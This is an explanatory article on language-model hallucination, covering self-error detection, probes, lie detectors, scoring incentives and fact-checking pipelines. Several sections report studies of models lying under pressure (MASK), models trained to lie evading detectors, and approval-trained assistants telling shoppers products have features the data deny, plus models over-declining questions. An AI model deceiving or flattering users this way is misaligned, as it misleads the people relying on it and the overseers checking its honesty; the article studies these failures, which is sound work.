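Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agree gave a similar result, 0.62 against 0.84. A model that has linked Obama with Chicago may well answer "Chicago" all five times.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to abstain. After training with 1,000 unassociated hallucinations to decline and 1,000 right answers to keep, it abstained on 82 percent of new questions of the unassociated kind. When they used associated hallucinations instead, it abstained on only 33 percent of new questions of that kind. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations declined 28 percent of the associated ones, about the same share as the 29.5 percent it declined of questions it had answered correctly.

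Associated errors resemble right answers partly because of how the researchers sorted the errors. They called an error associated if it depended on the name at least as much as right answers do on average, and then found that these errors look like right answers inside the network. They acknowledge that this makes the information-flow result unsurprising, but point out that they also interfered with the activations at the name and at the end of the sentence, which they had not used to sort the errors.

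*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models. The paper traces the model's "features", patterns of activation that each correspond to a recognisable concept. One group of features, active by default, makes the model reply that it cannot answer. Features for familiar people and things suppress this group, so the model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the group stays active and the model replies that it does not know.

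When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess. The same kind of error can occur without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognises, the model gave a famous one that he did not write. The mechanism responds to a familiar name, which doesn't guarantee that the model has information about the paper, so it protects against the Brenda Johnston error but not the Obama error.

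### Whether the two results conflict

Kumaran and colleagues report that models detect their own errors, while Cheang and colleagues question in their title whether models really know what they don't know. The findings conflict less than this suggests, because the two teams examined models at different moments. Cheang and colleagues examined the network as it was about to answer, when there was no finished answer to evaluate. Kumaran and colleagues examined it just after it had answered, and then asked it to judge the answer. Cheang and colleagues list this kind of question among the methods they did not test.

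Their results are also compatible in size. Gemma missed most of its errors, which Cheang and colleagues' account would explain if the missed errors were mainly associated ones. Neither paper reports sorting Gemma's answers in this way. A simple experiment would be to apply the blocking test to the wrong answers Gemma confirmed and to those it rejected, then compare the share of associated errors in each group.

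Kumaran and colleagues take the signal to mean that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, but on Cheang and colleagues' view, the same verdicts could come from something cruder, such as how strongly the model associates the answer with the name. Kumaran and colleagues tried to rule out one simple explanation by having Gemma answer each question 20 times and counting how often it was right. Their probe still added information after they controlled for this count.

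That control doesn't settle the matter, because counting correct answers can't distinguish an error the model recalls from one it makes up. A model would almost never be right if it always said "Chicago" for Obama, or if it guessed a different city for Brenda Johnston each time.

### What a correctness probe detects

Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict the model's verdict on its own answer. A probe trained on right and wrong answers is meant to detect correctness, but it could learn to detect that verdict instead, since a model usually endorses its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where the model endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

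Lu used four models with 7 to 14 billion adjustable numbers and two subjects, mathematics and film actors. Each model answered each question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Only clear judgements counted, where the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. This gave four groups:

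| | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

A simple correctness direction is the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. If it detects correctness, it should rank group B (right but rejected) above group C (wrong but endorsed). Lu calculated the direction on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight tests it ranked C above B, with scores from 0.57 to 0.87, although Lu had not used the model's judgements to calculate it.

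Lu then separated the two influences. Writing A, B, C and D for the average activations of the groups:

judgement direction = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

correctness direction = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The judgement direction scored above 0.5 every time at predicting the model's judgement in the other subject (0.57 to 0.93). The correctness direction scored below 0.5 every time at predicting correctness (0.17 to 0.44). In groups B and C the model rejected every right answer, so a score below 0.5 means that even the correctness direction tended to follow the model's judgement.

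The one exception was in Llama-3.1-8B, where the correctness direction for mathematics picked out right answers to new mathematics questions. Lu used simple averages, so a better probe might do better. Lu also deliberately chose unusual cases, so an ordinary probe may work acceptably on everyday answers, where correctness and the model's judgement usually agree. But a fact-checker would want a probe for the cases where they disagree, and if the probe repeats the model's judgement there, it adds nothing to asking the model directly.

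Truth directions seem to work better for simple statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on sentences supplied by the researchers, such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe separated true from false sentences of this kind almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32.

In layers 4 to 10, the same probe got negated sentences almost exactly backwards, but it handled negation well in the middle layers. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found in older models therefore depends partly on which layer is probed.

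The probes became unreliable when the truth of a sentence depended on several steps. For example, some sentences began "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" and then listed five cities. A probe trained on these sentences reached 0.82, but one trained on two-city versions scored only 0.57 on the five-city versions. Probes also did well on sums with one operation and badly on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models themselves could judge these sentences correctly, so a probe may have scored low because the network had not computed the answer and there was nothing to detect.

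The wording of the prompt mattered too. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a sentence about a city made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. With the question included, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to simple facts. A developer who wants to use a probe to catch errors would therefore have to test it with the same instructions, subjects and level of difficulty that the finished product will handle.

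### Lies and mistakes

Even a perfect lie detector would miss an honest mistake such as "Chicago". Research on lies is still relevant here because it covers much larger models.

*Did you lie?*, the UK AI Security Institute's study, tested four detectors on 31 downloadable models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers picked trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used instructions, pressure or role play to make it answer falsely. Because the models could produce the right answers, these falsehoods are much easier to detect than Gemma's errors.

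The first of the four detectors was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which received the whole transcript, including any reasoning. The second was a probe trained on the model's activations for true and false statements. The third was a probe that used the activations when the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?". The fourth used the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions. All four worked better on more capable models, and the rank correlations between capability and detection ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

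The detectors did much worse on the 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie. The researchers scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies recognised as honest. Random guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false facts | 85% | 52% |
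| Probe on "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

The detector that used the transcript scored 82 percent on the models trained to lie, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed a clear sign of the belief it denied. They did this to make sure that the models really held those beliefs.

They also reran an earlier test of the probe trained on facts, which had reportedly caught at least 96 percent of lies with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They found a mistake in how the original code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73 percent. A fair comparison of detectors therefore needs to consider how the testers chose the threshold as well as the score.

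### From small models to the largest ones

Apart from the work on lies and Anthropic's research on its own models, the recent experiments used models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Researchers choose these models because anyone can download them, examine every activation and alter the network, which outsiders can't do with the largest commercial models.

Results from small models are enough to refute the general claim that nothing in a text predictor can respond to its own errors. Gemma's verdicts were better than a fixed habit would produce, and interfering with the activations after the answer changed them. In models of any size, a probe may have learned the model's opinion instead of the truth, and a test that mixes the two kinds of hallucination may hide a failure on one of them.

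These percentages cannot be assumed to apply to larger models. A larger model knows more, so it makes fewer errors on the same questions, and the remaining errors may be of a different kind. Because fewer names are unfamiliar to it, it might lose its unassociated errors first, leaving a higher proportion of errors that resemble knowledge. A self-check could then catch a smaller share of errors even as accuracy rose. It could also catch a larger share, because a larger model may remember Honolulu strongly enough to reject "Chicago". The figures for Gemma and Qwen do not show which is more likely, because two models from different companies are not enough to establish a trend.

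It is also unclear how well reasoning models recognise their own errors. Kumaran and colleagues hypothesise that such models may have learned to act on the signal that follows an answer, for example by abandoning a line of reasoning that has gone wrong, but their experiments with Gemma and Qwen allowed no reasoning before the first answer. If so, a reasoning model might catch some errors before the user sees them. It might equally ignore the signal if its training rewarded a confident guess more than a correction.

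The verification test needs no access to the model's internals, so anybody can run it on a commercial chatbot with search switched off. The tester asks a few hundred questions with known answers, has the chatbot judge each of its answers in a fresh conversation, and counts how many right and wrong answers it confirms. Both counts matter because a chatbot that confirms 98 percent of its right answers may also confirm many of its wrong ones.

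## Whether training rewards true answers, guesses or admissions of ignorance

When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to check answers it had already given, it identified about a third of the wrong ones. A model may still give a wrong answer even if it can detect the error, because it learns to withhold doubtful answers only if its training rewards doing so.

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of answering a question correctly. If the developer gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", the model earns more points on average by guessing. Training on those points therefore makes confident guesses more likely and "I don't know" less likely.

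Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations persist because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The different dates suggest that it was guessing, whereas a model that repeatedly says Obama was born in Chicago is giving a consistent wrong answer.

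### Where the guesses come from

The argument begins with pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the best prediction after "was born on" spreads the probability over all 365 dates. The model then outputs one of them, which is almost certainly wrong. This happens even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version by comparing writing with sorting. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors, and they use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Any statement that the model rates as more probable than a set threshold counts as valid. The model's error rate when it writes then has a lower limit:

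error rate ≥ 2 × (share of items sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, and pretraining tends to make it small. For birthdays, V/E is also small because each person has 364 wrong dates. If the model can't tell right birthdays from wrong ones, it misclassifies close to half of the items, and nearly all the birthdays it writes will be false.

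The limit also depends on how often a fact appears in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays there appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a naturalist's net belong to species caught only once, the next butterfly has about a one in five chance of belonging to a new species. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because each appears many times.

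A finished chatbot could still avoid hallucinating despite this result. A program that answers from a small database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also points out that models can abstain. The second part of the argument is about why later training has not taught them to do so reliably.

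### The scoring rule

Let p be the chance that an answer is right. With one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, the expected scores are:

answering: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

abstaining: 0

Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever p, the chance of being right, is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

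The alternative is to choose a threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still scores zero, and the expected score for answering becomes:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right scores +0.6 on average under ordinary marking. Under the penalty it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

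| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Earlier versions of the American SAT already penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust to it. How confident the model should be before it answers depends on the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up weight limit for a lift could injure somebody.

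### Trying the rule on four models

In the later version of the paper, published in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) test whether ordinary marking discourages developers from reducing hallucinations. They gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, then added a simple safeguard. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

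The paper gives the share of right answers and the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Subtracting the score from the share of right answers gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 0.05, 0.28 |
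| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 0.07, 0.14 |

For GPT-5, the safeguard removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 7 right ones. Most users would welcome that, but GPT-5 would drop from 49 to 42 percent on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. When the scoring subtracted one point for each wrong answer, all four models scored better with the safeguard.

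The researchers also tried stating the scoring rule in the question. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, and with a stated penalty of 1, every model scored higher than it had without being told the rule. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

This overconfidence limits what a scoring rule can do on its own. A model that gives "Chicago" a 95 percent chance of being Obama's birthplace should answer even when a wrong answer is penalized 9 points. The penalty discourages low-confidence answers, so it won't stop a false answer given with high confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise warns that a wrong answer need not be a random guess, and that a reply can fail an exact-match test because the answer key lacks a valid alternative,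 such as another spelling of a name.

Kalai and colleagues also did not train a model under the new rule and compare it with one trained under the old rule. Their experiment shows which safeguards a leaderboard would reward. Their account of how much leaderboards caused the guessing rests on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning is plausible because developers use benchmark scores when they choose data and methods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when the preprint came out, and a developer can set its own rewards regardless of how public leaderboards score answers. OpenAI already ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

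There is some evidence that developers can change this behaviour. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, though it also got slightly fewer right. The paper includes the caveat that real users rarely say how sure a chatbot should be before it answers, so a model that abstains when it should if told the penalty for a wrong answer might still guess in an ordinary conversation. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary marking still rewards a guess when the search fails to find the answer.

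### Training for approval

Besides rewarding right answers, developers train models on which replies people prefer, and people may prefer a reply because it is pleasant. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users to gain their approval, whether or not the reply is accurate. Unlike a model that is guessing, a sycophantic model may have the right answer available and still give a different one.

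Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured what training for approval does to a model's claims. They took Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth and turned it into a number, the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between what the model claims and what it internally treats as true. The researchers estimated this "belief" by asking a multiple-choice question and recording the probability the model gave to each option. μ₁ is the average belief in statements the model claimed were true, μ₀ the average for those it claimed were false, σ the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q the share of statements it claimed were true.

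Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a 90 percent chance of being true and the other half a 10 percent chance. If it claims that the first half are true and the second half are false, r is 1 and the index is 0. If its claims have no connection with its beliefs, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes also has an index of 0, because r is −1 and the formula ignores the sign. A low index therefore means that a model isn't indifferent to truth, but it doesn't mean that the model is honest or that its beliefs are correct.

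The main experiment used an online shop called Marketplace. A user looks for a product with a particular feature, such as 5G, and can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of product data. The researchers picked the cheapest product and changed what the table said about the feature, giving 3,600 scenarios in three equal groups. Another language model classified what the assistant told the user. These are the shares of replies in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature:

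| Product data | Before training for approval | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The data do not say | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After the training, the assistant told most users that the product had the feature, regardless of the data. More than 80 percent of its replies received the top satisfaction rating. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's multiple-choice answers suggested that it had not become much more confused about the products and that the change was mainly in what it told users.

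This result helps explain how a model can have an internal signal that its answer is wrong and still give that answer to the reader. Gemma judged its answer only when asked separately. The shopping assistant could contradict correct information in its prompt because the reward had trained it to ignore that information.

Some of the misleading replies were paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by mentioning an investment fund's strong past returns and leaving out its risks. Checking each sentence of such a reply would reveal no error. Liang and colleagues estimated that paltering harmed users' purchases nearly twice as much after the training as before it. However, the study's human judges often disagreed about which replies were misleading in these ways, so the claims about product features are firmer evidence.

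The two models trained in this way, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, are small and old, and they were rewarded for user satisfaction immediately after the conversation, before the user could discover the mistake. On other sets of questions, misleading language became only modestly more common. These percentages show how much a model can change when training mainly rewards approval. They do not describe ChatGPT or Claude, because commercial developers combine approval with other rewards, including rewards for correct answers.

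### Knowing the answer and giving it

The MASK benchmark tests larger models for the same gap by comparing a model's neutral answers with what it states under pressure. Each of its 1,500 examples has a statement with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4 percent). A language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers.

The poverty rate shows how accuracy and honesty come apart. Imagine a task that pushes the model towards a low figure.

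| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 4% | 4% | No | Yes |

The model in the second row would do well on an ordinary knowledge test but still put a false figure in a press release. Ren and colleagues report that in early 2025, leading models lied on 27 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63 percent (Grok 2) of examples, with GPT-4o at 45 percent. As computing power grew, models tended to become more accurate but less honest, with fairly strong rank correlations of 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

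These rates would be misleading as estimates of everyday lying, because the researchers designed every example to tempt the model to lie. Some tasks involve writing text that would deceive other people, so a model that lies may be following its user's instructions. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so it also counts every evasive reply as a success. In a check of 150 examples, the automatic verdicts matched the researchers' own 86 percent of the time.

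### Acknowledging a false belief

A study by Suzgun and colleagues, which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025, is easy to misread as showing that chatbots fail to correct people's mistakes. The 2024 preprint, by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, sets out two separate tasks:

- Verification: "I believe that p. Is it true that p?"
- Confirmation: "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?"

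In the confirmation task, the user states a belief and asks whether they hold it, so the right answer is always yes. The 15 models gave that answer 92.1 percent of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4 percent of the time when it was false. In one example, the user says they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks whether they believe it. GPT-4o replied that this could not be determined. The models failed to acknowledge the belief, and may have been answering whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis instead.

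The models' average score rose to 80.7 percent when the false belief was attributed to someone else, with "James believes" in place of "I believe". They could evidently separate a belief from a fact in many cases, but did so less reliably when the user held the false belief. Ordinary sycophancy doesn't explain the gap, because a model that simply agreed with the user would have answered yes and scored full marks.

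It is harder to tell from the study how well the models correct a false belief, because the verification task accepted both "no" and "undeterminable" as right answers for false statements. A fact-checker would want separate counts, since answering "undeterminable" does not reject the claim. The models in the preprint, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Right, wrong and declined answers

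Tests that count abstentions separately can show which models guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each correctly described the people and things in the questions 38.8 percent of the time, so an accuracy score would have ranked them equally. But Llama gave a hallucinated description in 30 percent of cases and declined to answer in the remaining 31 percent, while Gemma gave a hallucinated description in 58.7 percent and declined in fewer than 3 percent.

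Models can also decline too often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in the same test. Such a model is safer than one that guesses, but it is little help to somebody who needs an answer unless it also suggests where to look.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a larger test of this kind. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to abstain rather than risk a wrong answer. If c answers are correct, i incorrect and p partly correct, and the model abstains a times, the scores are:

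accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

The index uses the scoring rule described earlier, with a penalty of 1. The hallucination rate is easy to misunderstand because it covers only the questions the model didn't get right, and gives the share of those that it answered wrongly.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57 percent, but a hallucination rate of 86 percent, according to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026). The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly and 37 incorrectly, and it mostly declined the other six. Artificial Analysis ranked it first for accuracy but third on its index, with 20 points. Claude Opus 4.7 had 26 points and a hallucination rate of 36 percent, which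 together imply an accuracy of about 46 percent.

The next table works out the missing figures from the published ones. The last column applies the stricter penalty of 3.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Index (penalty of 1) | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 | −109 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 | −54 |
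| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 | −13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 | −5 |

(Rounding makes one row add up to 101.)

GPT-5.5 still tended to guess, and its hallucination rate was higher than GPT-5's, but it gave fewer wrong answers because it had more knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 had less knowledge than GPT-5.5, but a larger share of its answers were correct, about 70 percent against 61 percent, excluding partly correct answers.

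Scores on the index have risen quickly. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mainly because it gave more correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, led with 33 in April 2026. By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 43, with an accuracy of 65 percent, according to Artificial Analysis.

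In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with an index score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy at 67 percent. Fable 5.1's scores imply a hallucination rate of roughly 73 percent, meaning that it gave wrong answers to that share of the questions it didn't get right. Astra was not among the top three for accuracy, so it answered at most 65 percent of the questions correctly. Its index score then implies at most about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of at most about 60 percent. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1 of the test, so newer scores may not be directly comparable.

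MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate in that September ranking, at 1 percent. Judging by its name, it has about a billion parameters. A model that small is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it probably declined to answer almost every question. Readers therefore need an accuracy score to interpret a hallucination rate, just as they need a count of wrong answers to interpret accuracy.

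Artificial Analysis filtered the questions to challenge leading models, so they are harder than most of what people ask, and a chatbot with search could look some of them up. Error rates in ordinary use should therefore be lower. But the last column of the table shows that if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, a user would have been better off with no answers to these questions than with answers from any of the four models. Astra would have scored about 2 if its accuracy was 65 percent, and more if its accuracy was lower, because the same index would then mean fewer wrong answers. The models might have declined more often if the instructions had stated that penalty, although the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA still answered too often when the instructions stated it.

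## Checking a claim against outside sources

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer makes it abstain more often but gives it no new information about the question. A source check brings in outside documents, so it can catch an error even when the model's confidence is high, such as naming Chicago as Obama's birthplace.

Some of the best-known automatic source checks began as ways to score long answers. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split chatbot-written biographies into short statements and counted how many of them Wikipedia supported. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) searches the open web instead. As *SAGE* (2025) describes it, a language model splits the answer into statements, sends a Google query for each one and checks whether the results are relevant. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues,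 2026) presents a more recent design that takes one claim at a time and first determines whether it needs a search.

Such a check only scores answers, so a chatbot that uses one on its own answers also needs a step that rewrites them to correct errors.

### The Obama answer, step by step

Suppose a chatbot drafts the sentence "Barack Obama was born in Chicago and taught law there." The table shows a full check of this sentence.

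| Step | The Obama answer | What can go wrong | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | "Obama was born in Chicago"; "Obama taught law in Chicago" | The birthplace claim drops out | Part of the answer has no verdict |
| Select | Both claims are checkable | The system skips the birthplace because it seems obvious | The claim has a verdict but no query |
| Query | "Barack Obama place of birth" | "Obama Chicago" finds pages about his career | No result gives a birthplace |
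| Retrieve | His birth record and a biography | A page repeats the error | Several pages copy one source |
| Judge | The record contradicts the first claim, and the biography supports the second | A page about his teaching counts as support for the birthplace | The cited passage doesn't mention his birth |
| Combine | One claim of two has support | The average hides a serious error | A good overall score with a false claim in the list |
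| Revise | "Born in Honolulu and taught law in Chicago" | "Born in Honolulu and taught law there" | The new sentence fails a second check |

Splitting text into separate claims matters because one sentence often contains several facts. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's sentences had 4.4 facts each on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Each claim must also make sense by itself, because a query like "He taught law there" doesn't identify the person or the place. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) rewrote claims by hand, replacing pronouns and adding dates and places from the rest of the story. They also left out claims too vague to check, such as the claim that a tennis player "had a great match".

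A lost claim is hard to notice because every remaining check can succeed. If the splitter keeps only the claim about teaching, the Obama answer scores 100 percent even though it still gives the wrong birthplace. Claims that depend on a linking word are easy to lose. "He left politics because he was ill" can become "he left politics" and "he was ill", both of which may be true even if illness wasn't the reason he left.

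The wording of the query affects which evidence the system retrieves. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 write a supporting, refuting or neutral document about each claim as part of the retrieval step. About half of the evidence retrieved with each type of document was not retrieved with the other two. The model sometimes declined to write a supporting document for a claim it treated as false, which biased the search against the claim. Still, the final verdicts changed little, which could mean that each set of evidence was good enough or that the verdicts did not depend much on the evidence.

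The result also depends on the quality of the source. FActScore assumes that the knowledge source doesn't contradict itself, that nobody could dispute whether it supports a given statement, and that all statements matter equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, describes the method in the same terms. Wikipedia biographies come fairly close to meeting these conditions, though Min and colleagues found an article that credited a film with several awards in its text and only one in its table. The open web falls far short of them. For example, a search about Obama's birth may return an official record, a page that confuses his career with his childhood, and the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya.

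In the judging step, the passage may support the claim, contradict it or leave it open. The last case is the difficult one. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with search, that their annotators had marked as unsupported. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the statement. In another seven, the annotators had to read the whole page to notice an omission, such as a film missing from an actress's page. Three were the annotators' mistakes, typically because the fact was on a different page. So a missing fact may mean the claim is false or the checker has the wrong page.

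ChatGPT judged statements much more accurately when it was given documents. From memory, it estimated that 82 percent of InstructGPT's statements were true, while human annotators found support for only 42.5 percent. With passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 47.6 percent. Most of its remaining errors were unsupported statements that it accepted.

To combine the verdicts, FActScore uses a simple fraction:

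score = supported statements / all statements in the answer

The Obama answer scores 1/2. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and PerplexityAI 71.5 percent. In the published counts, about 12 percent of PerplexityAI's statements lacked support and another 16 percent were irrelevant to the person, often because it had copied whatever the search returned. Irrelevant statements lower the score even if they aren't false. A chatbot can also raise its score by writing less, because the score doesn't count omissions.

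### When search makes verdicts worse

Yao and colleagues measured how much a simple search helps a model check claims. They had GPT-4o write 47 news stories from prompts that contained errors, such as a wrong date for the 2024 Australian Open women's final, and extracted 697 claims from the stories by hand. They then had GPT-4o judge these claims with and without the top five Google results for each.

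| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | True claims, search | False claims, no search | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 67% | 38% | 70% |
| Wrong | 2% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| None given | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

(The table leaves out the few right verdicts with faulty reasoning.)

With search, GPT-4o's right verdicts rose from 49 to 69 percent of all claims, and its wrong verdicts rose from 4.7 to 13 percent. Search helped only with false claims and made GPT-4o worse at judging true ones. Of the 92 wrong verdicts after a search, 55 came from irrelevant results, 27 from faulty reasoning and 10 from searches that returned nothing.

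Part of the gain on false claims may come from GPT-4o's tendency to answer "false". False claims made up 76 percent of the set, so a program that rejected every claim would have been right more often than GPT-4o with search. The search returned nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lack of results led it to guess that the claim was false. Most of those guesses were right, but they weren't checked against any outside source.

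GPT-4o is an old model, and the search was basic, with one query per claim and short snippets instead of full pages. Newer systems are still worth testing for the same pattern. A test that includes only false claims will miss the ways search can make a model worse at judging true ones.

### Verdicts from memory

A system can retrieve the right page and still base its verdict on something else. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They asked a model whether one sentence, the premise, was enough to establish another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" establishes that he is a politician from Texas. They then swapped in a random premise about the same names, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not establish that, and counted every "yes" as a mistake.

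They also asked each model, with no premise, whether the second sentence was true. The next table gives the share of random premises that the models wrongly accepted.

| Model | Second sentence judged true | Not judged true |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 39.7% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.3% | 18.8% |
| PaLM-540B | 39.9% | 19.9% |

The models were about twice as likely to classify an irrelevant sentence as support for a conclusion if they already classified the conclusion as true. Later work, including *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024), calls this attestation bias, because the training text attests the conclusion. McKenna and colleagues could not search the training text, so they inferred which conclusions it attested from the models' own classifications.

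Two further experiments point to memory as the cause. When the researchers replaced names with labels, as in "location X exports tons of food Y", the models could no longer use what they had learned about the names, and the average rate of false acceptances fell from 31.3 to 16.6 percent. Explicitly telling the models to ignore whether the individual statements were true did not significantly improve the results. Replacing names with labels is not much use in fact-checking, though, because a fact-checker needs the names to search for sources.

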